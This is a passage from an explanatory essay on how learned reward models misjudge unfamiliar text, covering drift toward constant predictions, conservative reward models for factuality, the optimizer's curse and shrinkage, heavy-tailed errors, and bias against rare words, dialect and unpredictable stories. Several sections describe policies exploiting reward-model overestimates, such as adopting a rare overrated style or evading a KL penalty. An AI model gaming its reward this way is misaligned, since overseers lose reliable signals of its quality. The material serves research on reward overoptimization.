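Drift can also make a system cautious without any penalty. In another of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a network predicted the reward for giving a photo each of ten labels and for declining to answer. The right label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining earned nothing. A label picked at random is right one time in ten, so its constant is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, against 0 for declining. As the photos became noisier, the predictions moved towards these values and the system declined more often, while a standard classifier almost never declined.

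The system's caution came from the rewards. If the penalty for a wrong label had been only 0.1 points, the constant for each label would have been +0.01, slightly better than declining to answer, and the same drift toward the constant would have led the system to guess.

### Language models and their unfamiliar training examples

Most reward models are made by fine-tuning (further training) a base language model already trained on a large amount of text, and this changes where the constant prediction for unfamiliar inputs comes from. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied questions that resembled the fine-tuning data in style but went beyond the base model's knowledge. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by testing the base model on it. For TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, they sampled 12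 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones.

When the base model already has the relevant knowledge, fine-tuning can easily connect a question with its correct label. When it doesn't, training can still lower the loss by making the model predict whatever label unfamiliar examples usually have. The researchers call this a "blind guess". The blind guess minimises the average loss over only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, whereas the constant in the 2023 paper depended on the entire training set.

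The first test used question-answering models. One model learned to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data, and it gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model was fine-tuned with the same number of "I don't know" labels, scattered at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions. Its replies did not vary with unfamiliarity, so the effect depended on which examples had the label.

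The test on reward models used TriviaQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, was trained to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Half of the familiar training examples were correct answers and half were incorrect. The unfamiliar examples were all correct in one version of the data and all incorrect in the other.

Both reward models could tell right answers from wrong ones on new questions about familiar material. As the material became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether the answer was right or wrong. The first model therefore overestimated unfamiliar wrong answers, and the second underestimated unfamiliar right ones. The models had the same design and the same kind of input, and the labels on the unfamiliar training examples determined the direction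 of the error.

This is the clearest evidence against a built-in tendency to overestimate, though it comes from extreme labels and one small model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) added experiments with a second base model, Mistral 7B, when they published the paper at NAACL, a conference on language processing, but these covered only supervised training and reinforcement learning, not reward models. They cautioned that their account describes entirely unfamiliar examples, and that many real questions are partly familiar.

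### Conservative reward models

In ordinary development, nobody sets the labels for unfamiliar examples to all 1s or all 0s, but the source of the data can have a similar effect. Kang and colleagues' 2024 paper studied writing short biographies and summarising the plots of books and films. An automated checker called FActScore counted the true and false claims in each text, and the reward was 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one. The checker was too slow and expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning, so a reward model had to predict its results.

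One experiment compared two reward models built on Llama 2 7B. The "standard" one was trained on texts written by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 may correctly state facts that Llama 2 doesn't know, so some of the material unfamiliar to the reward model has high labels. If the reward model bases its scores for unfamiliar claims on the labels of unfamiliar training examples, it should give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, including false ones.

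To build the "conservative" one, they took these steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama 2 7B to write biographies or plot summaries.
2. Have it write texts for a set of prompts.
3. Score those texts with the fact checker.
4. Train the reward model, also built on Llama 2 7B, on the texts and their scores.

The writer and the reward model are now unfamiliar with the same subjects. On those subjects, the writer tends to make things up, the checker gives the text low scores, and the reward model learns to associate unfamiliar material with low scores. The method doesn't require a measure of uncertainty and subtracts nothing from the prediction.

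On new texts from the fine-tuned Llama 2, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the unfamiliar cases and the conservative one did not. The researchers then used each reward model for reinforcement learning, starting from the same supervised model. The average share of facts that were true was:

| | Supervised training only | With standard reward model | With conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
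| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The two policies trained with reward models stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative model stated far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model described a furry yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative model correctly said the show used puppets but wrongly called it a series of short films.

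Overestimates do more damage than underestimates in this setting partly because of the point system. A claim that is true with probability p is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average, so the policy should include it only if p is above 60%. A claim with a 30% chance of being true is worth −1.5. If the reward model estimates the chance at 70%, it predicts +0.5 and the policy learns to include the claim. If it estimates 10%, it predicts −2.5, which is also wrong, but the policy still correctly leaves the claim out. An underestimate does harm only when the claim is more than 60% likely to be true, and even then the policy can write something vaguer and lose at most two points.

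The experiment is weaker evidence about unfamiliarity than it first appears. For these tasks, it measured a subject's unfamiliarity by the number of false facts the base model produced about it. Unfamiliar subjects therefore had low true rewards almost by definition, and any predictor that responded too little to its input would overestimate those rewards. The tests on MMLU and TriviaQA avoid this problem because they plot right and wrong answers separately.

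The two reward models differed in the source of their training texts as well as in their unfamiliar labels. The conservative model was trained on texts by Llama 2, which also generated the texts it later scored. The standard model was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, so the texts it scored came from a different source than its training data. Some of the conservative model's advantage may come from having trained on more relevant examples. Training both reward models on Llama 2's texts and varying only the number of unfamiliar true claims in the data could separate the two explanations.

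In a later, related method, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores the truthfulness of each claim with a reward model tied to the base model. The score favours claims that probably lie within the base model's reliable knowledge. A policy could raise its average score by making only a few safe claims, so the method also rewards it for covering facts that the base model can state correctly.

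### What carries over to pairwise training

The reward models in these experiments learned from absolute labels, such as 1 for correct or a total of fact points. Most reward models for chat assistants learn from pairs of responses, and their loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A model that gives every response the same score therefore has the same loss whatever that score is.

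A model that can't tell two responses apart does best in pairwise training by giving them the same reward. If the drift seen in other networks carries over to reward models, a reward model should become undecided between two unfamiliar answers to the same prompt. If people would prefer one answer 90% of the time, an undecided model would put its win rate at 50%, underestimating it by 40 percentage points and overestimating the other answer's by the same amount.

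The word-scrambling experiment by LeVine and colleagues is consistent with this, since heavy damage to the summaries made the reward model much less confident. Lighter damage did not, so the drift may begin only at some distance from the training data. Strange prompts had much less effect than strange responses. Even when the researchers replaced the prompts with random words, confidence and accuracy fell less than they expected. A reward model might therefore score a fluent, conventional answer quite confidently even if the question is unlike anything in its training data.

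The argument for pessimism depends on a different comparison, between an unfamiliar answer and an ordinary one, and the theory doesn't predict which will score higher. In the 2023 experiments, the biases ended up near the average label because training fitted them to the labels. In pairwise training, a bias added at the last step shifts both scores equally and cancels out of the loss, so the comparisons don't affect it. Biases in earlier layers do affect the gap between the scores, but nothing moves their combined effect towards the average score of ordinary answers. If an unfamiliar answer's signal fades to nothing, the remaining score could be above or below those of most ordinary answers. Shifting all the scores afterwards, as Stiennon and colleagues did to make human summaries average zero, doesn't change this, because the remaining score moves by the same amount as the others.

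The base model may partly determine the scores that the comparisons leave open. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, a Gemma reward model had given its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama reward model to variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

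The new study found the pattern across the ten models. Among the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers, an average of five were words about relationships and none were words about achievement and independence. For the Llama models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to the words, before any preference training. The difference was hard to remove when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

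One-word answers are probably rare in preference data, so these reward models were extrapolating, and their scores kept a pattern from the base model rather than collapsing to a single constant. Malik and colleagues found a milder effect with whole responses: reward models tended to rank text from their own base model a little higher than other reward models did. If scores partly follow the base model's probabilities, text with low probability under that model might lose points, which would be an underestimate whenever the text is good. But both studies compared reward models with one another, not with human judgments of unfamiliar text, so they don't show whether reward models overestimate or underestimate its value.

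Comparison data can also determine whether a reward model scores unfamiliar answers above or below ordinary ones, if some pairs contain one of each. Suppose the model can't distinguish one unfamiliar answer from another, or one ordinary answer from another, and the unfamiliar answers win a share p of these mixed pairs. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the unfamiliar score minus the ordinary score is log(p / (1 − p)), which is +0.85 if unfamiliar answers win 70% of the time and −0.85 if they win 30%. If the people judging the pairs like specific detail and don't check it, answers full of obscure claims will often win, and the reward model will learn to score such claims highly. A developer could counteract this by adding pairs in which a plain correct answer beats a detailed invented one, but the model would then also give lower scores to obscure details that are true.

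## Why the option chosen for its high score is overestimated

When a system picks the highest of many scores, as the household robot did with forty untried dishes, that score tends to be too high even if the errors average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which discusses business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

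Their simplest example has three options, all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error. With ten options the average is 1.54, with 100 it is 2.51, and with 10,000 it is 3.85. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-N, uses a standard upper bound for this average, √(2 ln N), which rises more and more slowly as the number of options, N, grows.

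These figures assume errors that are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), but the effect itself doesn't depend on either assumption. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then

estimate(winner) − value(winner) ≥ estimate(winner) − value(best) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best)

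Suppose the errors in each option's estimate average zero, where the error is the estimate minus the true value. The option with the highest estimate is chosen, so its estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value can't be higher. The error in its estimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error in the best option's estimate averages zero. The error in the chosen option's estimate therefore averages zero or more, and it averages more than zero if the errors sometimes cause a worse option to be chosen.

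The overestimate is smaller when the options differ in true value. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the best one is chosen 73% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, the best one is chosen 92% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.21.

Overestimation can occur even with a single option if the system accepts it only when it looks good. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) consider a change that would make things worse by 1 point, where the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. A system that adopts the change only if it looks like an improvement will adopt it 16% of the time, and in those cases its estimate will be too high by 1.53 points on average.

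### An example with familiar and unfamiliar options

A system that chooses between familiar and unfamiliar options has another problem, because its estimates for the unfamiliar ones are less accurate. Suppose it has 100 options of each kind, and the true values in both groups average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in its estimates also average 0 in each group, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar options and 2 for unfamiliar ones.

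An estimate is the true value plus an error, so the estimates are more spread out than the true values. Their standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 for familiar options and √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 for unfamiliar ones. The highest of 100 estimates is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.80 for familiar options and 5.61 for unfamiliar ones.

To find out what these winners are really worth, we need the share of the variation in estimates that comes from true values. Statisticians call this the reliability:

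reliability = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard deviation of the errors. The reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8 for familiar options and 1/5 = 0.2 for unfamiliar ones. If the true values and errors are both normally distributed and the true values average zero, an option's expected true value is its estimate times the reliability.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
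|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Highest of 100 estimates | 2.80 | 5.61 |
| True value of that option | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Overestimate | 0.56 | 4.49 |

If the system picks the option with the highest of the 200 estimates, that option will be unfamiliar more than 99% of the time. On average, its estimated value is about 5.6 points and its true value is about 1.1, while the familiar option with the highest estimate would have given 2.24.

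Yet the estimates for unfamiliar options are not biased upward in general. The lowest-scoring unfamiliar option has an average estimate of −5.61 and a true value of −1.12, so the system underestimates it by the same 4.49 points, but never chooses it. Someone who checked only the chosen options would wrongly conclude that the system overrates unfamiliar options in general.

The estimates for unfamiliar options are still useful. An unfamiliar option picked at random is worth 0 on average, and the highest-scoring one is worth 1.12. The mistake is to compare that option's score with a familiar option's as if both were equally accurate.

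### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as uncertain evidence and combining it with a prior, which is what one would expect of such an option before seeing the estimate. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

corrected estimate = m + reliability × (estimate − m)

where m is the average true value of options of that kind. This is called shrinkage because it moves each estimate towards m. In the example m is zero, so the unfamiliar winner's 5.61 becomes 1.12 and the familiar winner's 2.80 becomes 2.24. The system now picks the familiar option and gets twice as much value. To beat a familiar option, an unfamiliar one would need an estimate four times as high.

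The number of options doesn't appear in the formula, although the optimizer's curse gets worse as the number grows. Senn (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's explanation: a Bayesian's conclusion about an option already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the option was chosen in advance or because it looked good. (Some pessimism penalties do grow with the number of options.)

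If every option has the same reliability and the same m, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. For example, if all 200 options had errors with a standard deviation of 2, the correction would multiply every estimate by 0.2 and the same option would win. A system that skipped the correction would expect too much from that option, but it would still make the best choice it could with those estimates. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, says that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate of the result, not a bad decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns experiments that compare several treatments, similarly separates the estimate of a treatment's benefit from regret, which is how much better the best available treatment would have been. Regret depends only on which treatment one selects.

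In best-of-N, subtracting the same penalty from every answer therefore doesn't change which one the user gets. The size of the overestimate does matter if the system can also leave things as they are, because that option's value is estimated without error. Suppose the status quo is certainly worth 2 points, and the system is considering the best-looking of 100 unfamiliar changes. If it relies on the uncorrected estimate of 5.61, it will make the change, which is worth only 1.12 points on average, and so lose an average of 0.88 points.

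Some predictions don't need shrinking. The proof assumes that errors average zero for options of any given true value, as they do when the estimate is the true value plus random noise. A reward model could instead predict the average true value of all options it can't distinguish. An option it scores at 1.12 would then be worth 1.12 on average, even when that score is the highest. Training with squared error pushes a network towards such predictions on inputs like its training data.

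The drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found also pulls predictions together, so it could partly correct the overestimate for unfamiliar inputs. If it multiplied the noisy estimates by exactly 0.2, the best of 100 unfamiliar options would score 1.12 and need no further correction. Shrinking the score again would make the system too cautious. But nothing in training ensures that a network shrinks its predictions by the right amount on inputs it has never seen.

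### Where the prior comes from

A common objection to the Bayesian correction is that nobody knows the right prior. Ben-Haim describes Smith and Winkler's solution and then asks where the probabilities would come from. Senn reports a similar warning from Dawid, who thought Bayesians should consider carefully under what sort of prior they can ignore selection.

The objection matters because the choice between familiar and unfamiliar options can depend on the prior. The example assumed that the true values of unfamiliar options had a standard deviation of 1. At 1.5, the best-looking unfamiliar option is worth about as much as the best-looking familiar one, and above 1.5 it is the better choice. A larger standard deviation is quite possible, since unusual ideas might include both more disasters and more breakthroughs than ordinary ones.

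If unfamiliar options are worth 1.12 points more than familiar ones on average, the two winners are again worth the same. If unfamiliar options are worth 1 point less on average, as the third premise of the argument for pessimism would suggest, the unfamiliar winner is worth only 0.12 points.

One reply is that declining to use a prior doesn't avoid the problem, because taking the estimates at face value amounts to assuming a reliability of 1. That assumption is correct only if the estimates have no errors or the true values are infinitely spread out. Some shrinkage is therefore justified for noisy estimates, even when nobody knows exactly how much.

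We can often estimate the prior from data, too. If the estimates for unfamiliar options have a variance of 5, and checking a sample of them shows that the errors have a variance of 4, the true values must have a variance of about 1.

Hu and Tang tried something similar with language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it does better on a small test. They used a prior from a separate pilot run to predict how much the test would overstate the first accepted rewrite's improvement. With 16 test questions, the predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 percentage points and the actual overstatement averaged 9.1. With 64 questions, the averages were 3.8 and 3.2. The predictions were less accurate for some individual tasks. On one task with 16 questions, the predicted overstatement was 7.0 points and the actual overstatement was 12.9.

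Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a form of shrinkage for online experiments that adjusts to each experiment and is less sensitive to the choice of prior. One can also retest the winner on fresh data. Hu and Tang found that testing the original and the final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although individual results were still off by about 6 points.

These replies are convincing when someone can check the true values of a sample of similar options. For example, a developer can ask people to judge a few hundred answers in an unusual style. Nobody can check a sample of outcomes like cities on Mars, so the prior for them has to come from a general view about whether large changes tend to help or harm. The Bayesian correction therefore can't replace an argument for the third premise.

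### Errors that several options share

In the two-group example, each option's error was independent of the others. But a single reward model scores every answer, and it may make the same mistake about all answers of a certain kind.

Smith and Winkler use two equally valuable options to show why it matters whether errors are independent. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points. If the two options always have the same error, the chosen option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the average error is zero.

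Shared errors can reverse the conclusion of the two-group example. Suppose all 100 unfamiliar options share a single error, drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and have no other errors. The system then ranks them correctly, so the one it scores highest is the best of the 100. It is worth 2.51 on average, compared with 2.24 for the familiar winner. Multiplying each unfamiliar estimate by 0.2 would make the system reject the better option.

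The optimizer's curse persists in this case. If the system picks whichever of the two winners has the higher uncorrected estimate, it picks the unfamiliar one about 44% of the time, mostly when the shared error is positive. When it picks the unfamiliar option, it overestimates that option's value by about 1.7 points.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, between 40% and 56% of the variance of the errors was common to all the rewrites in a round. Those errors came from using a small set of test questions, so the share could be different for a reward model extrapolating to unfamiliar text. But the result suggests that a correction should estimate shared errors separately from those specific to each option, which a single measure of uncertainty for each option doesn't do.

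### Rare but very large errors

When true values and independent errors are both normally distributed, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value. In the unfamiliar group, each extra point in the estimate corresponds to 0.2 points more expected true value. Searching through more options therefore keeps raising the expected true value of the option chosen, even though the overestimate also grows.

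This can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good option. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if such errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than true value does, the expected true value of high-scoring options eventually falls back to the average for all options as the score rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

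A simplified example shows how a longer search can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the options are familiar and have the same errors as before, except that one in 1,000 also gets 20 extra points by mistake. (Subtracting 0.02 from every estimate keeps the average error at zero.) The highest-scoring of 100 options is worth about 2.0 on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is worth only about 1.2, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has the extra 20 points, and an option with those points is chosen however bad it is.

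A KL penalty can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's answers is scored 1,000 points too high. If the policy gives such answers 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 10 points. The KL is only about 0.08, so with τ at 0.5 the penalty is 0.04 points. The other 99% of the policy's answers are the same as before, so users see almost no improvement. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policy can always achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL.

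They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normal or light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would score extremely highly. The best text they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 and would gain only 0.03 points. This is good evidence against the worst case for those models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

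Light-tailed errors guarantee a good result only if they are also independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. In one of their examples, true values have a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for options worth between −1 and 1, and are zero for all other options. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. But only about one option in a billion is truly worth more than 6, while about one in several hundred of the options worth between −1 and 1 gets an estimate above 6. Almost every option with an estimate that high is therefore worth 1 or less.

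They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall when they optimised hard against small reward models, even though reward models' scores seem to be light-tailed.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually can't measure a reward model's error on every possible answer, only its average error on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small enough average error guarantees that a policy trained on the scores will be good, but how small depends on how rare the rarest outputs are in the data. For language models, which can write an enormous number of different answers, the error would have to be impractically small.

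Suppose one style of answer makes up one in 100,000 of the training examples, and the reward model overrates it by 100 points. This adds only 0.001 points to the average error, so a test on similar data would probably not reveal it. But a policy trained on the scores can learn to write every answer in that style. If the starting model also used the style once in 100,000 answers, the KL would be about 11.5. With τ at 0.5, the penalty would be about 5.8 points, much less than the 100 points the policy gains.

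Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers, but the training data may contain hardly any written with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could give those answers a high score without noticeably increasing its training error. Adding examples of one style still leaves many others uncovered, and Fluri and colleagues prove that in some cases no training distribution is safe.

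These are worst-case results. A training distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model with a small average error would lead to a bad policy, however unlikely developers are to end up with that model. The researchers point out that deep learning often does better than its worst case. Their proofs show that a reward model with a low average error can still seriously overestimate value, but not how often this happens.

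An equally large underestimate of the rare style would be just as hard to detect, but the policy would simply avoid that style.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found large overestimates with standard statistical methods. They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, and designed it so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A widely used method, which uses one predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit, gave an estimated employment gain of about 60%.

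They also proved that this can happen when the predictive model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, and even when a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the choices. Methods that prevent overfitting pull predictions towards zero where data are scarce, so two models trained in the same way can make the same mistake there. Bai and colleagues had the same worry about testing one reward model with another. After seeing the critique, the developers of one of the refugee-matching systems re-estimated its benefits without a predictive model and still found real gains.

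## How reward models score unfamiliar text that was not optimised

Selecting text for its high scores can make any noisy reward model appear to overestimate. Testing the second premise separately, that errors on unfamiliar inputs lean towards overestimation, therefore requires text that nobody picked for its score. Several studies have run reward models on rare words, dialect and unpredictable prose, and most found lower scores for unusual wording, which is not what the premise suggests. But a low score is an underestimate only if the text deserves a higher one, and few of the studies checked whether it does.

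### Rare words

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the source of the "Love" and "Freedom" result, reports the most thorough search. It scored every entry in the vocabularies of ten reward models, about 128,000 for those built on Llama and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including emoji and scraps of computer code. Most entries scored low and a few scored far above the rest. In one Llama model, the average score was −6.8. "Freedom" came top with 3.4, and ".assertFalse", a piece of code that surely merits a low score, came last with −11.4.

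The researchers compared the scores of ordinary words with how often each word appears in written and spoken English. Words that appear more often scored higher. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for the question about the "best" thing ever, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst".

The effect arises partly because cheerful words are common in English and also make good answers to the first two questions. Once the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from the base model, which gives common words a higher probability. Christian and colleagues' later work on inherited values makes this more plausible, because it traced differences in the words that reward models score highest to their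 base models' probabilities.

If a reward model scores the rarer of two equally good one-word answers lower, it underestimates that word relative to the other. But tone is a crude measure of how good an answer is. People may prefer "love" to "felicity" because they understand it at once, and this analysis had no human ratings to check against.

In a separate test, the same study compared reward models with human judgments. Visitors to the website EloEverything choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The researchers collected 1.8 million of these choices and had the reward models score the same items. The average correlation between human and model rankings was 0.29, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between pairs of reward models was higher, at 0.55.

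Many of the largest errors involved everyday terms. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Computer" fell from about 96th to about 1,350th, and "Black people" from about 203rd to 6,591st. The researchers think training against harmful answers may explain the low rank of "Black people", because references to minority groups appear so often in rejected responses. When one item drops in a ranking, others rise, so the average error is always zero. The test can therefore show which items a model underrates relative to others, but it can't show whether the model overrates unfamiliar items unless someone also sorts the errors by familiarity.

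### Dialect

A dialect offers a better test than replacing one word with another, which changes the answer. The same answer can be written in both a common and a less common dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that is scarce in preference data. They used a program to convert 1,843 prompts from the original RewardBench into AAL, along with the preferred and rejected response to each. The program changes the grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and respells some words to match their pronunciation.

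All 17 models became less accurate at picking the preferred response, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. As with the translated Reddit summaries, this doesn't show whether the models scored the unfamiliar text too high or too low, because both responses in each pair had changed dialect.

A second comparison kept the meaning nearly fixed. The researchers scored each response in both versions, and every model gave the AAL version a lower average score, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated text from the respelling program 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so some of the gap could be a fair penalty for stilted writing.

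The pattern did not hold when Mire and colleagues tested 2,365 passages written by people, mostly tweets, in African American Language (AAL) and in mainstream English. Nine reward models scored the AAL versions significantly higher, including the model with the strongest preference in either direction. Six scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant preference.

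This test has its own weaknesses, because the passages had no prompts and tweets are unlike the chatbot answers that reward models learn from. In the first test, the program rewrote mainstream text as AAL, whereas most of the human pairs began as AAL tweets that someone rewrote in mainstream English. A reward model that gave lower scores to rewritten text of any kind would therefore score mainstream English higher in the first test and AAL higher in the second.

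All 17 models also scored mainstream replies higher than AAL replies when the user's prompt was in AAL. This may not be a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite Finch and colleagues (2025), who found that AAL speakers rated a chatbot using AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English. If many users feel that way, a lower score for the AAL reply correctly predicts their preferences, even when the reply is well written.

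### Text that sounds like a particular model

Language models have recognisable styles, and a reward model might favour the styles it knows. Malik and colleagues found a sign of this in reward models' slight preference for answers from their own base model. They compared eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, but couldn't hold the answers' quality fixed. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu disagreed about the same answers, so at least one group must be wrong, but the comparison can't show whether, for example, the Llama-based models overrate Llama's answers or the others underrate them.

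Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured familiarity more directly. For each of 4,800 responses, they calculated how predictable the text was to one language model and subtracted the median for nine others:

familiarity to model m = predictability under m − median predictability under the other models

Predictability here is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the text, divided by the text's length in bytes. The subtraction removes whatever makes a response predictable to all the models, such as plain wording, and leaves what is typical of one model.

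Across five reward models, the correlation between score and familiarity averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, so familiarity explained roughly 1% of the variation in how the responses ranked. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Scores were not more strongly correlated with familiarity to the reward model's own base model than with familiarity to other models. For example, one reward model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with familiarity to Qwen3-8B and 0.24 with familiarity to Qwen2.5-7B.

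That reward model gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2, with correlations of about −0.1. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is weaker than most of the other models compared, so text in its style may be worse. Fein and colleagues did not control for quality, so the correlations could reflect bias, real differences in quality, or both.

### When people prefer the familiar too

All these comparisons treat human judgment as the standard, but people also favour familiar text. Zhang and colleagues (2025) called this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. When two answers are equally correct, people tend to prefer the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of these preferences would keep the bias.

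A simple formula shows how it could work:

reward = quality + α · log p

where p is the probability of the answer under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. Suppose α is 0.5 and two answers are equally good, but one is ten times less probable. It loses 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15 points, and people choose it only 24% of the time.

Whether a reward model is wrong to predict this 24% depends on what it is supposed to predict. Its signed error is zero if the true reward is what people choose, but if the true reward is quality, the model underestimates the unusual answer by 1.15 points, as do the people who trained it. In that case, a pessimism penalty for being unusual would increase the underestimate.

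The bias also grows when a policy trains on the scores. If training starts from the base model, the best policy for the biased reward under a KL penalty of weight τ raises p to the power 1 + α/τ. When α and τ are both 0.5, the power is 2, so an answer that was ten times as likely as an equally good one becomes a hundred times as likely.

Trained models write in a narrower range of ways than base models, but that alone doesn't show that reward models or people undervalue unusual text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) names typicality bias as a root cause of the narrowing, but also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. A model can pick up that habit by imitation without any reward model preferring it.

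### Predictable and unpredictable stories

If preference training passes on a bias towards familiar text, the bias should show up when trained models compare other models' writing. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) studied two families of 7-billion-parameter language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, starting with the base model, the model wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Unlike reward models with a score layer, these judges are language models that choose between A and B, but developers use them for much the same purpose.

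The trained models wrote more predictable stories than their base models did. When OLMo-2's base model scored the Zephyr stories, average surprisal per token (a measure of how improbable the text is) was about 24% lower for the trained models than for the base model. When Zephyr's base model scored the OLMo-2 stories, the drop was 7–9%.

Training hardly changed how the models judged stories. The researchers measured how much a judge's choice depended on which story was more predictable, with length held constant. When they asked which story was better, training raised no judge's preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. They used only ten writing prompts, so an increase of about 5 points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already leaned towards predictable stories by two or three points in a typical pair, while Zephyr's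 judges leaned slightly the other way.

The study is evidence against a strong effect of training, but it doesn't rule out a bias already present in the base model. It cites Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that language models acting as judges gave predictable text higher scores than human raters did. This comparison with human scores is close to a measure of signed error, and it suggests that the judges underrate unpredictable text relative to predictable text.

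Quality was again a problem, because each pair compared stories from two stages of training, and the less predictable story usually came from a less trained model. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build fairer pairs, in which one Zephyr model wrote two equally good stories that differed only in predictability. They failed, and that failure is probably the study's most useful result on overestimation.

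Sampling the model's words more randomly made its stories less predictable but also less coherent. Asking it for an improbable story didn't make them less predictable. The two researchers rated four of the more randomly sampled stories, each paired with an ordinary one, without knowing which was which. They gave the ordinary stories 5 out of 5 for coherence and the others 2, 3, 4 and 4. In the story rated 2, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, "hasn't existed for centuries".

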